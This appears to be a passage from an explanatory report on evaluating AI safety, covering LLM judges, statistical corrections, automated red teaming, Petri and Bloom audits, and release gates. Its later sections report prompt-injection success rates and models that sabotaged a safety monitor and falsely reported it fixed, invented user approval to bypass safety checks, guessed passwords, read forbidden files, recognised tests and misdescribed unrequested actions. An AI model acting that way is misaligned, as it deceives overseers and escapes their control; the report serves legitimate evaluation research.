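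Disagreement within a jury is still useful for choosing which answers people should read, and it can also help in choosing test prompts. Schwinn and colleagues raised average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 requests that judges classified most accurately. But a benchmark built this way leaves out the subtler harms, where reliable measurement may be most needed.

### Stress-testing a judge

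RAND's harness lets developers test a judge before they rely on it. A language model alters answers, some in ways that should change the judge's verdict and some in ways that should not. A second model can check the alterations, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. The harness then compares the judge's verdicts with the expected ones.

| Check | What changes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
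| Label flip | The substance, so that the answer now deserves the opposite verdict | The verdict changes |
| Format | Blank lines, spaces or indentation | The verdict stays the same |
| Paraphrase | The wording, but not the meaning | The verdict stays the same |
| Length | The answer becomes longer or shorter with the same content | The verdict stays the same |
| Repetition | Nothing | The verdict stays the same |
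| Graded scale | New answers, written to deserve each possible score | The judge gives the intended score |
| Agent transcripts | Steps in a longer task, edited to add or remove a violation | The verdict follows the edit |

In Dev and colleagues' trial, no judge did well on everything. On HarmBench, the four judges averaged 50–62% on the three format checks and 72% on paraphrases, so formatting changes such as extra spaces seemed to cause more trouble than new wording. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, they averaged higher on the format checks (73–83%) than on paraphrases (58%). Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on both benchmarks and cost a fraction of what the other judges did.

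The trial used only 10 to 16 original items per benchmark, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The scores also combine errors caused by the alterations with errors the judge already made on the original answers. A judge that misclassifies an original answer and gives the same verdict on the reformatted version will fail the format check, even though the formatting had no effect. On HarmBench, the judges averaged only 68% on the repetition check, where nothing had changed, so the alterations can't explain the whole shortfall. A developer using the harness should therefore score the unaltered answers first, then count how many verdicts change after the alterations. Norman and colleagues suggest further checks, including swapping the order of answers in comparisons, running the judge at least three times and using at least two different benchmarks.

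Agent transcripts, which record an AI system carrying out a task over many steps, need the most human work. A violation may occur in only one step. A model tried to add violations to 16 transcripts, but people had to correct 14 of them, mainly because the model's safety training interfered. As judges, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations but wrongly flagged only 1 of 16 transcripts that should have passed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each missed 2 and wrongly flagged 1, and the best jury of three judges did no better.

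## Correcting machine verdicts with a small human sample

People can correct an LLM judge's estimate of how often a model misbehaves by labelling a random sample of the same answers. Their labels show how often the judge flags acceptable answers and how often it misses bad ones. These error rates can't be worked out from the judge's verdicts alone. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows this limit for judges that compare answers in pairs, where the comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for a certain style.

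### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave a correction that uses the test's *sensitivity* and *specificity*. For a judge, sensitivity, or recall, is the share of unsafe answers that it flags. Specificity is the share of safe answers that it doesn't flag, or one minus the false positive rate.

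The flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 8% of 10,000 answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%, half the raw figure.

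| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Safe | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

In practice, nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly, and a small error in either can greatly change the corrected estimate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. But the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance, is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

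Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt the method to language models and give the variance of the corrected rate, which is the square of its standard error:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate among n answers, θ is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity, and b is the specificity. The estimates of a and b come from m₁ answers that people labelled unsafe and m₀ that they labelled safe.

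If people label a random 500 of the 10,000 answers, they should find about 20 unsafe answers, of which the judge flagged 16, and 480 safe ones, of which it flagged 24. The formula then gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. More than 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. An estimate of specificity based on 480 safe answers could easily be off by one percentage point, which amounts to 96 false alarms across all 9,600 safe answers.

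### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method skips the sensitivity and specificity and measures the judge's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the machine's average over all items and add the average difference between human and machine labels in the random sample:

estimate = machine average + average of (human label − machine label)

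In the example, the judge flags 8% of all the answers. In the sample of 500, it flags 40 (8%) and people find 20 unsafe (4%). The average difference is therefore −4 percentage points, and the estimate is again 4%.

The standard error is about 1.1 points. The human sample alone, in which 20 of the 500 answers were unsafe, gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, so using the 10,000 machine verdicts made the estimate less precise.

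Suppose that by chance the sample contains 46 flagged answers instead of 40, and 23 unsafe ones instead of 20. The human figure is 4.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points too high. The prediction-powered estimate is 8% + (4.6% − 9.2%), or 3.4%, which is 0.6 points too low. The method corrects for the extra flags as if each one were an extra unsafe answer, although 60% of this judge's flags are false alarms.

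*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) corrects this by giving the machine a weight λ, chosen according to how well its labels track the human ones:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (machine average overall − machine average in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. The best weight in the example is about 0.4. For the unlucky sample, the estimate becomes 4.6% + 0.4 × (8% − 9.2%), or about 4.1%. The standard error falls to about 0.7 points.

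| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 8% | 0.3 | 7.5% to 8.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen with 500 human labels | 4% | 1.4 | 1.2% to 6.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | 4% | 1.1 | 1.9% to 6.1% |
| 500 human labels alone | 4% | 0.9 | 2.3% to 5.7% |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 4% | 0.7 | 2.5% to 5.5% |

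Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval but the only wrong estimate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and found that the usual 95% interval around its raw rate almost never contained the true rate. Their corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

### How much human labour a judge saves

The weighted method makes 500 human labels as informative as about 690 would be without the judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction R², the squared correlation between human and machine labels. Here R² is 0.29, so about 350 human labels with the judge would match the precision of 500 without it. This reduction is useful, but people still have to read hundreds of answers.

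A better judge would save more human labels, and reducing its false alarms would help more than reducing its misses. Raising the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.95 would make the 500 labels worth about 800. Raising the specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 instead would make them worth almost 1,200.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is wrong more often than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of randomly sampled human labels needed by more than half. The judge in the example is wrong about 560 answers and the model about 400, so this limit applies. The limit becomes harder to avoid as models get safer, because a judge evaluating a model that gives one unsafe answer in 1,000 would have to make fewer than one mistake in 1,000.

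High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed either, since a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people on 96% of the example's answers. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on two popular benchmarks, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

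Lee and colleagues reached a similar result with the Rogan–Gladen correction. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, even the small model GPT-4.1 mini was good enough to improve precision.

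*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds that prediction-powered methods usually have less bias in small samples and more efficient intervals than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The correction is at a disadvantage in these comparisons because it does not use the share of unsafe answers in the human sample. Not using that share is an advantage, however, when the human labels come from an older batch of answers.

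### When the correction fails

Suppose the developer reuses the 500 labels to correct the judge's verdicts on a new model, which gives unsafe answers 10% of the time. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 12.5% of the answers. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate, (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old difference of 4 points and gives 8.5%.

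Neither method works if the judge's error rates have changed. A new model might add warnings to its harmless answers, and the judge might mistake some of these for dangerous content. If specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.93 while the true rate stayed at 4%, the judge would flag 9.9% of answers, and the old correction would give an estimate of 6.6%. The developer would report that the new model was much less safe than the old one, when the two were equally safe. An update to the judge or its instructions could cause the same error.

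*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to a benchmark's biology questions. Fiedler measured each judge by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, a comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

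The quantity Fiedler measured, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. A weak judge makes it small, which magnifies any error in the numerator. A one-point error in specificity moves the corrected rate by a little over a point when the denominator is 0.75, but by about eleven points when it is 0.09. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting this quantity for each model, with a confidence interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. The interval for the final rate should include uncertainty from both the large set of machine labels and the small set of human ones.

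The human sample must also be random. Reviewers often read only the flagged answers, because most of the problems are there. In the example, they would find that 40% of the flags are right and might conclude that 3.2% of all answers are unsafe. They would miss the 80 unsafe answers that the judge didn't flag, however many flagged answers they read.

Sweden's official hate crime statistics cover only the reports that police officers have marked as possible hate crimes. Experts read these reports and confirmed about 2,700 hate crimes in 2022. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson, 2025) also sampled the unmarked reports and estimated that the police had missed another 2,260 to 4,452.

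Finally, these methods assume that the human labels are correct. If reviewers catch every unsafe answer but also mark 1% of safe ones as unsafe, they will put the example's rate at about 5% instead of 4%. Correcting the judge against their labels would reproduce this error, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. A few hundred labels from careful experts may be more useful than thousands from poorly instructed reviewers. Dorner and colleagues point out that such reviewers' labels need correcting in the same way as a judge's.

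### Sampling for rare harms

Random sampling requires a large sample when a harm is rare. If a share r of items is harmful, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/r items.

| True rate | Items needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Items needed to find ten on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 250 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
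| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100,000 |

Finding one harmful item shows that the harm exists but is weak evidence of how common it is. The harm may also exist when a sample contains no examples of it. If people read 3,000 random items and all are harmless, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

When unsafe answers are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can also badly distort the corrected rate. Suppose only 0.1% of answers are unsafe and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as before. It will flag about 5.1% of answers, almost all of them wrongly. If the developer estimates the specificity at 0.96 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate is 1.4%, fourteen times the true rate. If the estimate is 0.94, the corrected rate is −1.25%, which is impossible.

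Stratified sampling uses the judge's verdicts to help choose which answers people label. The developer divides the answers into groups, or strata, samples each at random, and weights the results by group size. In the 10,000-answer example, the flagged group is 8% of the answers but contains 80% of the unsafe ones. Neyman allocation, a standard rule, assigns more labels to groups that are large or contain a mix of safe and unsafe answers. Here it would assign about 160 of the 500 labels to flagged answers and 340 to the rest. The standard error would fall to about 0.6 points, lower than for any method in the earlier table that uses human labels.

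GLIDE, a software library described in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), automates this choice and can also send people the items on which the machine's verdicts seem least reliable. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines stratification with the weighted correction.

Stratifying works less well when the unflagged group is very large. Waldetoft and colleagues used a classifier to divide nearly 1.5 million police reports from 2022, of which about 0.4% concerned hate crimes. One of the researchers then read 100 reports from each group and found 60 hate crimes in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged one. The standard calculation gave a total of 4,618 with a standard error of only 263, because it treated the unflagged group as if it certainly contained no hate crimes. But finding none in 100 reports is compatible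 with a rate of up to 3%, or about 43,000 hate crimes in a group of that size.

Their best method used the classifier's score instead of a simple division. It chose reports with probability proportional to the score, then weighted each hate crime in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A hate crime half as likely to be chosen as another therefore counted twice as much. With 200 labels, this gave an estimate of 6,051 with a standard error of 548. A simple random sample would have needed about 28,000 labels for the same precision.

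A real hate crime that the classifier scores near zero rarely enters the sample, but when it does, its huge weight can push the estimate far too high. The method also depends on more human labelling than the small sample suggests, because the classifier had learned from more than 100,000 reports that experts had labelled in earlier years. A developer looking for a new kind of harm would have no such collection.

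### Letting the judge abstain

The methods above correct a total, but they don't show which verdicts are wrong. Another approach lets the judge decide only the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to a stronger model or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes how to do this with a stated limit on the error rate.

1. People label a random set of about 500 items, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each.
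2. The developer chooses a target, such as at least 90% agreement with people, and a confidence threshold close to 1.
3. For the items above the threshold, the developer calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for chance.
4. If the limit is below 10%, the developer lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the calculation, stopping before the limit exceeds 10%.

The allowance for chance makes the test stricter than it may look. If 200 items are above the threshold and the judge's verdicts differ from people's on 12 of them (6%), the upper limit at 90% confidence is just under 9%, and the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements (8%), the limit is about 11%, and the threshold fails.

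Jung and colleagues tested the method on comparisons between summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, and repeated the test on 1,000 random divisions of the data. The system met the target in 91% of the divisions, in line with the chosen confidence level, and gave a verdict on 56% of items. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold chosen from the observed error rate and no allowance for chance, gave a verdict on slightly more items (58%) but met the target in only 47.5% of the divisions.

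Models tend to be overconfident, so their confidence scores should be used with care. Jung and colleagues asked each judge the same question up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and lowered its confidence score when its answers conflicted. They also tried cheaper models first and used GPT-4 only when those were unsure. On Chatbot Arena, this method met a target of 85% agreement with people while deciding 63% of comparisons, of which GPT-4 handled fewer than a fifth. When GPT-4 decided every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. People also disagreed with one another more on the comparisons the system left undecided, which suggests that these were the hard ones.

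Two 2026 papers extend the method. The judge in Badshah, Emami and Sajjad's *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* checks factual answers. When it is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains only if it is still unsure. The guarantee holds for thresholds fixed in advance. Searching many pairs of thresholds for the best one weakens it, so the researchers also report a stricter version that accounts for the search. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues found that confidence becomes a poor guide when a judge chooses among 10 or 20 answers. Their system first narrows the choice to a shortlist, then picks one answer or abstains.

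All of these guarantees assume that new items resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues' system still met its targets more than 90% of the time when the answers came from models not in the labelled set, but these were ordinary chatbot answers and did not include attacks designed to fool a judge.

An overall guarantee can also be nearly useless for safety testing. If 4% of answers are unsafe, a judge that confidently labels every answer safe meets a guarantee of 95% agreement but misses every unsafe answer. A developer should therefore set a separate limit on the error rate among "safe" verdicts. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of these verdicts are wrong, people would have to check about 300 of them at random and find no mistakes.

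Abstention can also distort the overall rate. If the judge abstains on most of the unsafe answers, the answers it does judge will make the model look safer than it is, so the total has to include human verdicts on the ones it skipped. At the coverage that Jung and colleagues achieved on Chatbot Arena, people would have to read about 3,700 of 10,000 answers. This may be worthwhile when each verdict leads to a decision about a particular answer or user, but estimating a rate from a random sample of 500 requires far less reading.

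## Generating tests and auditing behaviour with AI agents

A judge can only find the faults that the test prompts bring out, and people write prompts slowly. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) automated red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One model wrote questions for a chatbot, and a classifier checked the replies for offensive language. This found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Training the question writer with rewards for provoking bad replies made it provoke more of them, but its questions became less varied.

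Developers now do this on a much larger scale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked. Google's *Responsibility & Safety* describes an internal team that constantly attacks Gemini with automated methods. Google says this has made the model much better at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while using tools.

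The result of such a test depends heavily on the attacker. Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. It includes prompt injection tests that the security company Gray Swan ran on coding tasks, first with an automated attacker and then with a stronger version trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with Anthropic's injection detectors off.

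| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but less safe against the stronger one. Fable 5.1's figures also partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the second test, a separate safety classifier diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. Both attackers had trained on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage real attackers usually lack.

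### How an automated audit works

Jailbreak searches look for one kind of failure, in which a model gives in to an attacker. Developers also want to know what a model does when nobody is attacking it but the situation is tempting or ambiguous. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this purpose, in October 2025. One of its first uses was to find out whether a model working inside a company would report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. An audit of this kind has six steps:

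1. A person describes the concern and a rough scenario in ordinary language. Anthropic calls this a seed instruction.
2. A language model called the *auditor* plans the scenario. It invents a company, gives the tested model a job there and hides evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files.
3. The auditor plays the user and asks for something routine, such as a summary of some documents for tomorrow's meeting. It also simulates the tools, so when the tested model opens a file or sends an email, the auditor makes up the result.
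4. The tested model responds over many turns. The auditor adapts to what it does, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.
5. A judge scores the transcript for deception, flattery, power-seeking and other traits.
6. People read the transcripts with the worst scores, and often revise the seed instruction and run it again.

Anthropic then varied the scenario one feature at a time, which takes only minutes of a researcher's time per variation. Models tried to report wrongdoing much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and somewhat less often when the company's leaders were not involved. Some models tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that these models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

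Petri is designed for exploring. Once researchers know which behaviour they want to study, they can measure it with a second tool, Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, writes many scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Its main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

| Tool | What people supply | Scenarios | Main result |
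|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, October 2025 | Seed instructions on many behaviours | 111, run on 14 models | Scores on many traits, and transcripts to read |
| Bloom, December 2025 | A description of one behaviour, with or without examples | Three sets of 100 for each of four behaviours, run on 16 models | How often the behaviour occurs |
| Petri 2.0, January 2026 | Seed instructions | 181, each run by two different auditors | Scores from three judges, and transcripts |
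| Petri 3.0, May 2026 | Seed instructions and, optionally, the tested model's real product software | More than 170 built in | Scores and transcripts, with Bloom for closer study |

Petri's scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute values depend on how many scenarios could plausibly bring out a trait, and that this number is largely arbitrary.

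### Testing the auditor on known faults

Nobody knows how often a model really flatters or deceives people, so an audit's results are hard to check. Gupta and colleagues first tested Bloom's judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Both had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by looking at mistakes these two models made.

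They then used hidden instructions to give models ten known quirks, and checked whether Bloom could distinguish each altered model from the original. It succeeded with nine. It failed with self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the original model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

The choice of auditor still matters. One quirk made a model more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the altered and original models' scores differed by only about one point on the ten-point scale. With the other auditors, they differed by about six. A team using only GPT-5 might have concluded the quirk was absent.

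Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless models for comparison. Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who normally helps audit new Claude models had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

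On its own, the software exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two and nearly always scored individual transcripts correctly, but the evidence did not show up in the averages or the summary report. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 instead of 2. The average rises by only about 0.07 points, which is easy to miss if the model also behaves oddly in harmless ways. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one of them, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported that the problem was fixed.

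The experiment was harder than a normal audit in one way, because the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the comparison had been with a released model, average scores would have identified all three saboteurs. But the experiment was easier in a more important way, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour or recognise a test.

### What audits found in 2026, and what they missed

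Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes several problems found through the automated audit and other methods.

| Behaviour | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Helping with misuse, and believing unverifiable claims of authorisation, more readily than Opus 5 | Automated audit |
| Guessing passwords when a task began at a login screen | People reading records of training |
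| Getting around safety checks, in one case by inventing a quotation in which the user gave approval | Automated monitoring of real work inside Anthropic |
| Reading files outside a test environment | An outside tester |

The password guessing began with faulty training tasks that gave the model no password but rewarded it for getting in. In a follow-up test, every production Claude model tried to get past the login screen in every run, so the behaviour was not new. Anthropic had checked its training tasks with older models that could not find some of the exploits, and had not rechecked the older tasks after improving its methods. It found that about half of its computer-use tasks rewarded cheating or made it possible.

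The outside tester saw Fable 5.1 read the forbidden files in one of thousands of trials, then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same earlier. Anthropic considers the incident minor, partly because the model did not hide its actions. But it acknowledges that outside evaluators also caught the cybersecurity test incidents it had recently disclosed, which its own evaluations had missed.

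Some of these behaviours are very rare. The monitoring system flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. Audits are more likely to reveal such behaviour because they concentrate on situations likely to prompt it, but somebody has to think of those situations. Anthropic says its audit covers little of what happens in very long tasks or when several AI agents work together. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate but that its list of blind spots left out some known gaps, including thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

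OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the drop could be due to undetected misbehaviour.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* separates automated results from human evaluation and red teaming. It reports the automated results as increases or decreases, which show whether the model has improved but not how often it fails. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) describes a more informative test, in which Gemini models were given coding tasks in Google's alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue other goals secretly. The models did not do so unprompted, but they sometimes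 attempted sabotage when the researchers gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to be more goal-directed.

### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. According to Forkast, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and found that the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise tests less often or just mention them less often. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.1 and found signs that it sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

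Some clues that a model is being tested are unavoidable. For example, a researcher can't find out how a model handles secret information without giving it a secret. Other clues can be removed, such as a user who behaves implausibly or evidence that is too easy to find. To reduce these, Petri 2.0 added a filter that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if the message seems unrealistic. The team also revised the seed instructions by hand, because the auditor tended to fill gaps in vague instructions with unlikely details. For Claude models, spoken test awareness fell by a median of 37% with the filter, 22% with the new instructions and 47% with both.

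These changes also led several models to take fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had overlooked the temptation, which now appeared later and among more routine material, so the drop did not necessarily reflect better behaviour. A test that hides the temptation well therefore needs a separate check that the model noticed it.

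Another approach is to build tests from real material. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how often a model shown an audit and a genuine conversation picks the audit as the real one. A perfect imitation would score 50%. Petri's audits for reward hacking scored 4.6%, and giving the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code raised this to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the artificial settings had probably not been suppressing much of it. That may not hold for other kinds of misbehaviour, or for models that are better at gaming tests.

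*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that giving Petri a tool that wrote more natural user messages made the complete audits no harder to distinguish from real conversations. The harmful subject matter and the odd course of the conversations seemed to give them away.

Dish, an addition to Petri 3.0, runs the tested model inside its real product software. According to Meridian Labs, the model then receives the same instructions and tools as in normal use, while the auditor acts as the user. The auditor therefore invents much less, but it still has to choose a situation and act it out.

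### Variety and shared blind spots

A large number of machine-written tests may contain only a few ideas. At one of Bloom's settings, a set of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios with four variations on each. Gupta and colleagues found that some scenarios nearly always bring out a behaviour and others almost never do, so variations on a scenario add limited information. A standard formula for grouped samples gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

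effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number based on each scenario, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same scenario. With 50 tests, five per scenario, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of tests is about 17.

The model that writes the tests also influences their content. When Gupta and colleagues asked for questions to test political bias, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than other models, while GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones. In another experiment, they ranked four Claude models by how much each favoured its own work. The order of three of them changed considerably with the amount of reasoning Bloom's evaluator did, but Sonnet 4.5 was almost always the least biased. Researchers should therefore publish Bloom's settings along with its scores.

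If the auditor, the judge and the tested model all come from one company, they may share blind spots. Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic used auditors from two companies and judges from three, so each tested model received 1,086 scores from 362 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and misdescribing them when questioned.

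Independent ownership addresses the concern that a company might shape a public test to suit its own models. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026. Petri was already a major part of the UK AI Security Institute's tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

Auditors need sources of new scenarios beyond their own habits. Anthropic recommends drawing on real incidents and other people's research, and testing drafts on older models, which misbehave more readily and so make it easier to tell whether a scenario works. It added 70 scenarios to Petri 2.0, including some in which AI agents collude, and invites outsiders to contribute more. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it also began measuring attempts to escape a test environment, the kind of behaviour that the outside tester had caught.

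## Deciding whether to release a model or a feature

Tests and audits produce rates, scores and transcripts, and somebody has to turn them into a decision to launch, delay or cancel. Companies do this with a *release gate*, a set of conditions that a model or feature must meet before users get it. A gate for a new version of a chatbot might look like this, with invented figures:

| Condition | Result for the new version | Verdict |
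|---|---|---|
| At most 1% unsafe answers to 1,000 hostile prompts | 0.8% | Pass |
| No less safe than the current version, which scored 0.5% | 0.8% | Unclear |
| At most 3% refusals of harmless requests | 2.1% | Pass |
| No serious concerns from expert testers | Two find its tone "odd" | Somebody has to decide |

The first pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight unsafe answers in 1,000 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 1.4%. A stricter gate could require 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, which would allow at most four unsafe answers. But that gate would reject a model with a true rate of 0.5% more than half the time. Only a larger test reduces both the risk of passing a model above 1% and the risk of rejecting one below it.

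Comparing versions takes even more data. The difference between 0.5% and 0.8% is 0.3 percentage points, but its standard error is about 0.36 points, so the new version may be no worse than the old one. Detecting a true 0.3-point difference four times out of five would take about 11,000 prompts per version, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same prompts.

Real release gates also contain many tests. If a model is exactly as safe as its predecessor and each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. People then have to judge which failures are noise, and a team with a launch date has a motive to call all of them noise.

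Rerunning the tests can make the release decision less reliable if the team keeps only the best result. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1.3% would pass the first condition about a quarter of the time. With three attempts, each using fresh prompts, the model's chance of passing at least once rises to about 58%.

Developers need to run evaluations repeatedly during training to see whether their fixes work, so Google uses separate assurance evaluations as an independent check. It advises against training the model or any classifiers on the assurance data. These evaluations cover every safety policy as well as dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological hazards or cyberattacks. Google also uses red teaming and tests that outside experts can design themselves. It warns that capable models score close to 99% on some public benchmarks, so those benchmarks can barely show whether a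 new version is better.

### Who decides about the gravest risks

For risks such as biological weapons, the large developers have published frameworks that combine tests with decisions by senior people. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, automated tests indicate whether a model may have crossed a capability threshold, and slower expert studies check the result. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to launch. In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, an alert from early-warning tests can start a review, and a governance body must accept a written safety argument before the model's release.

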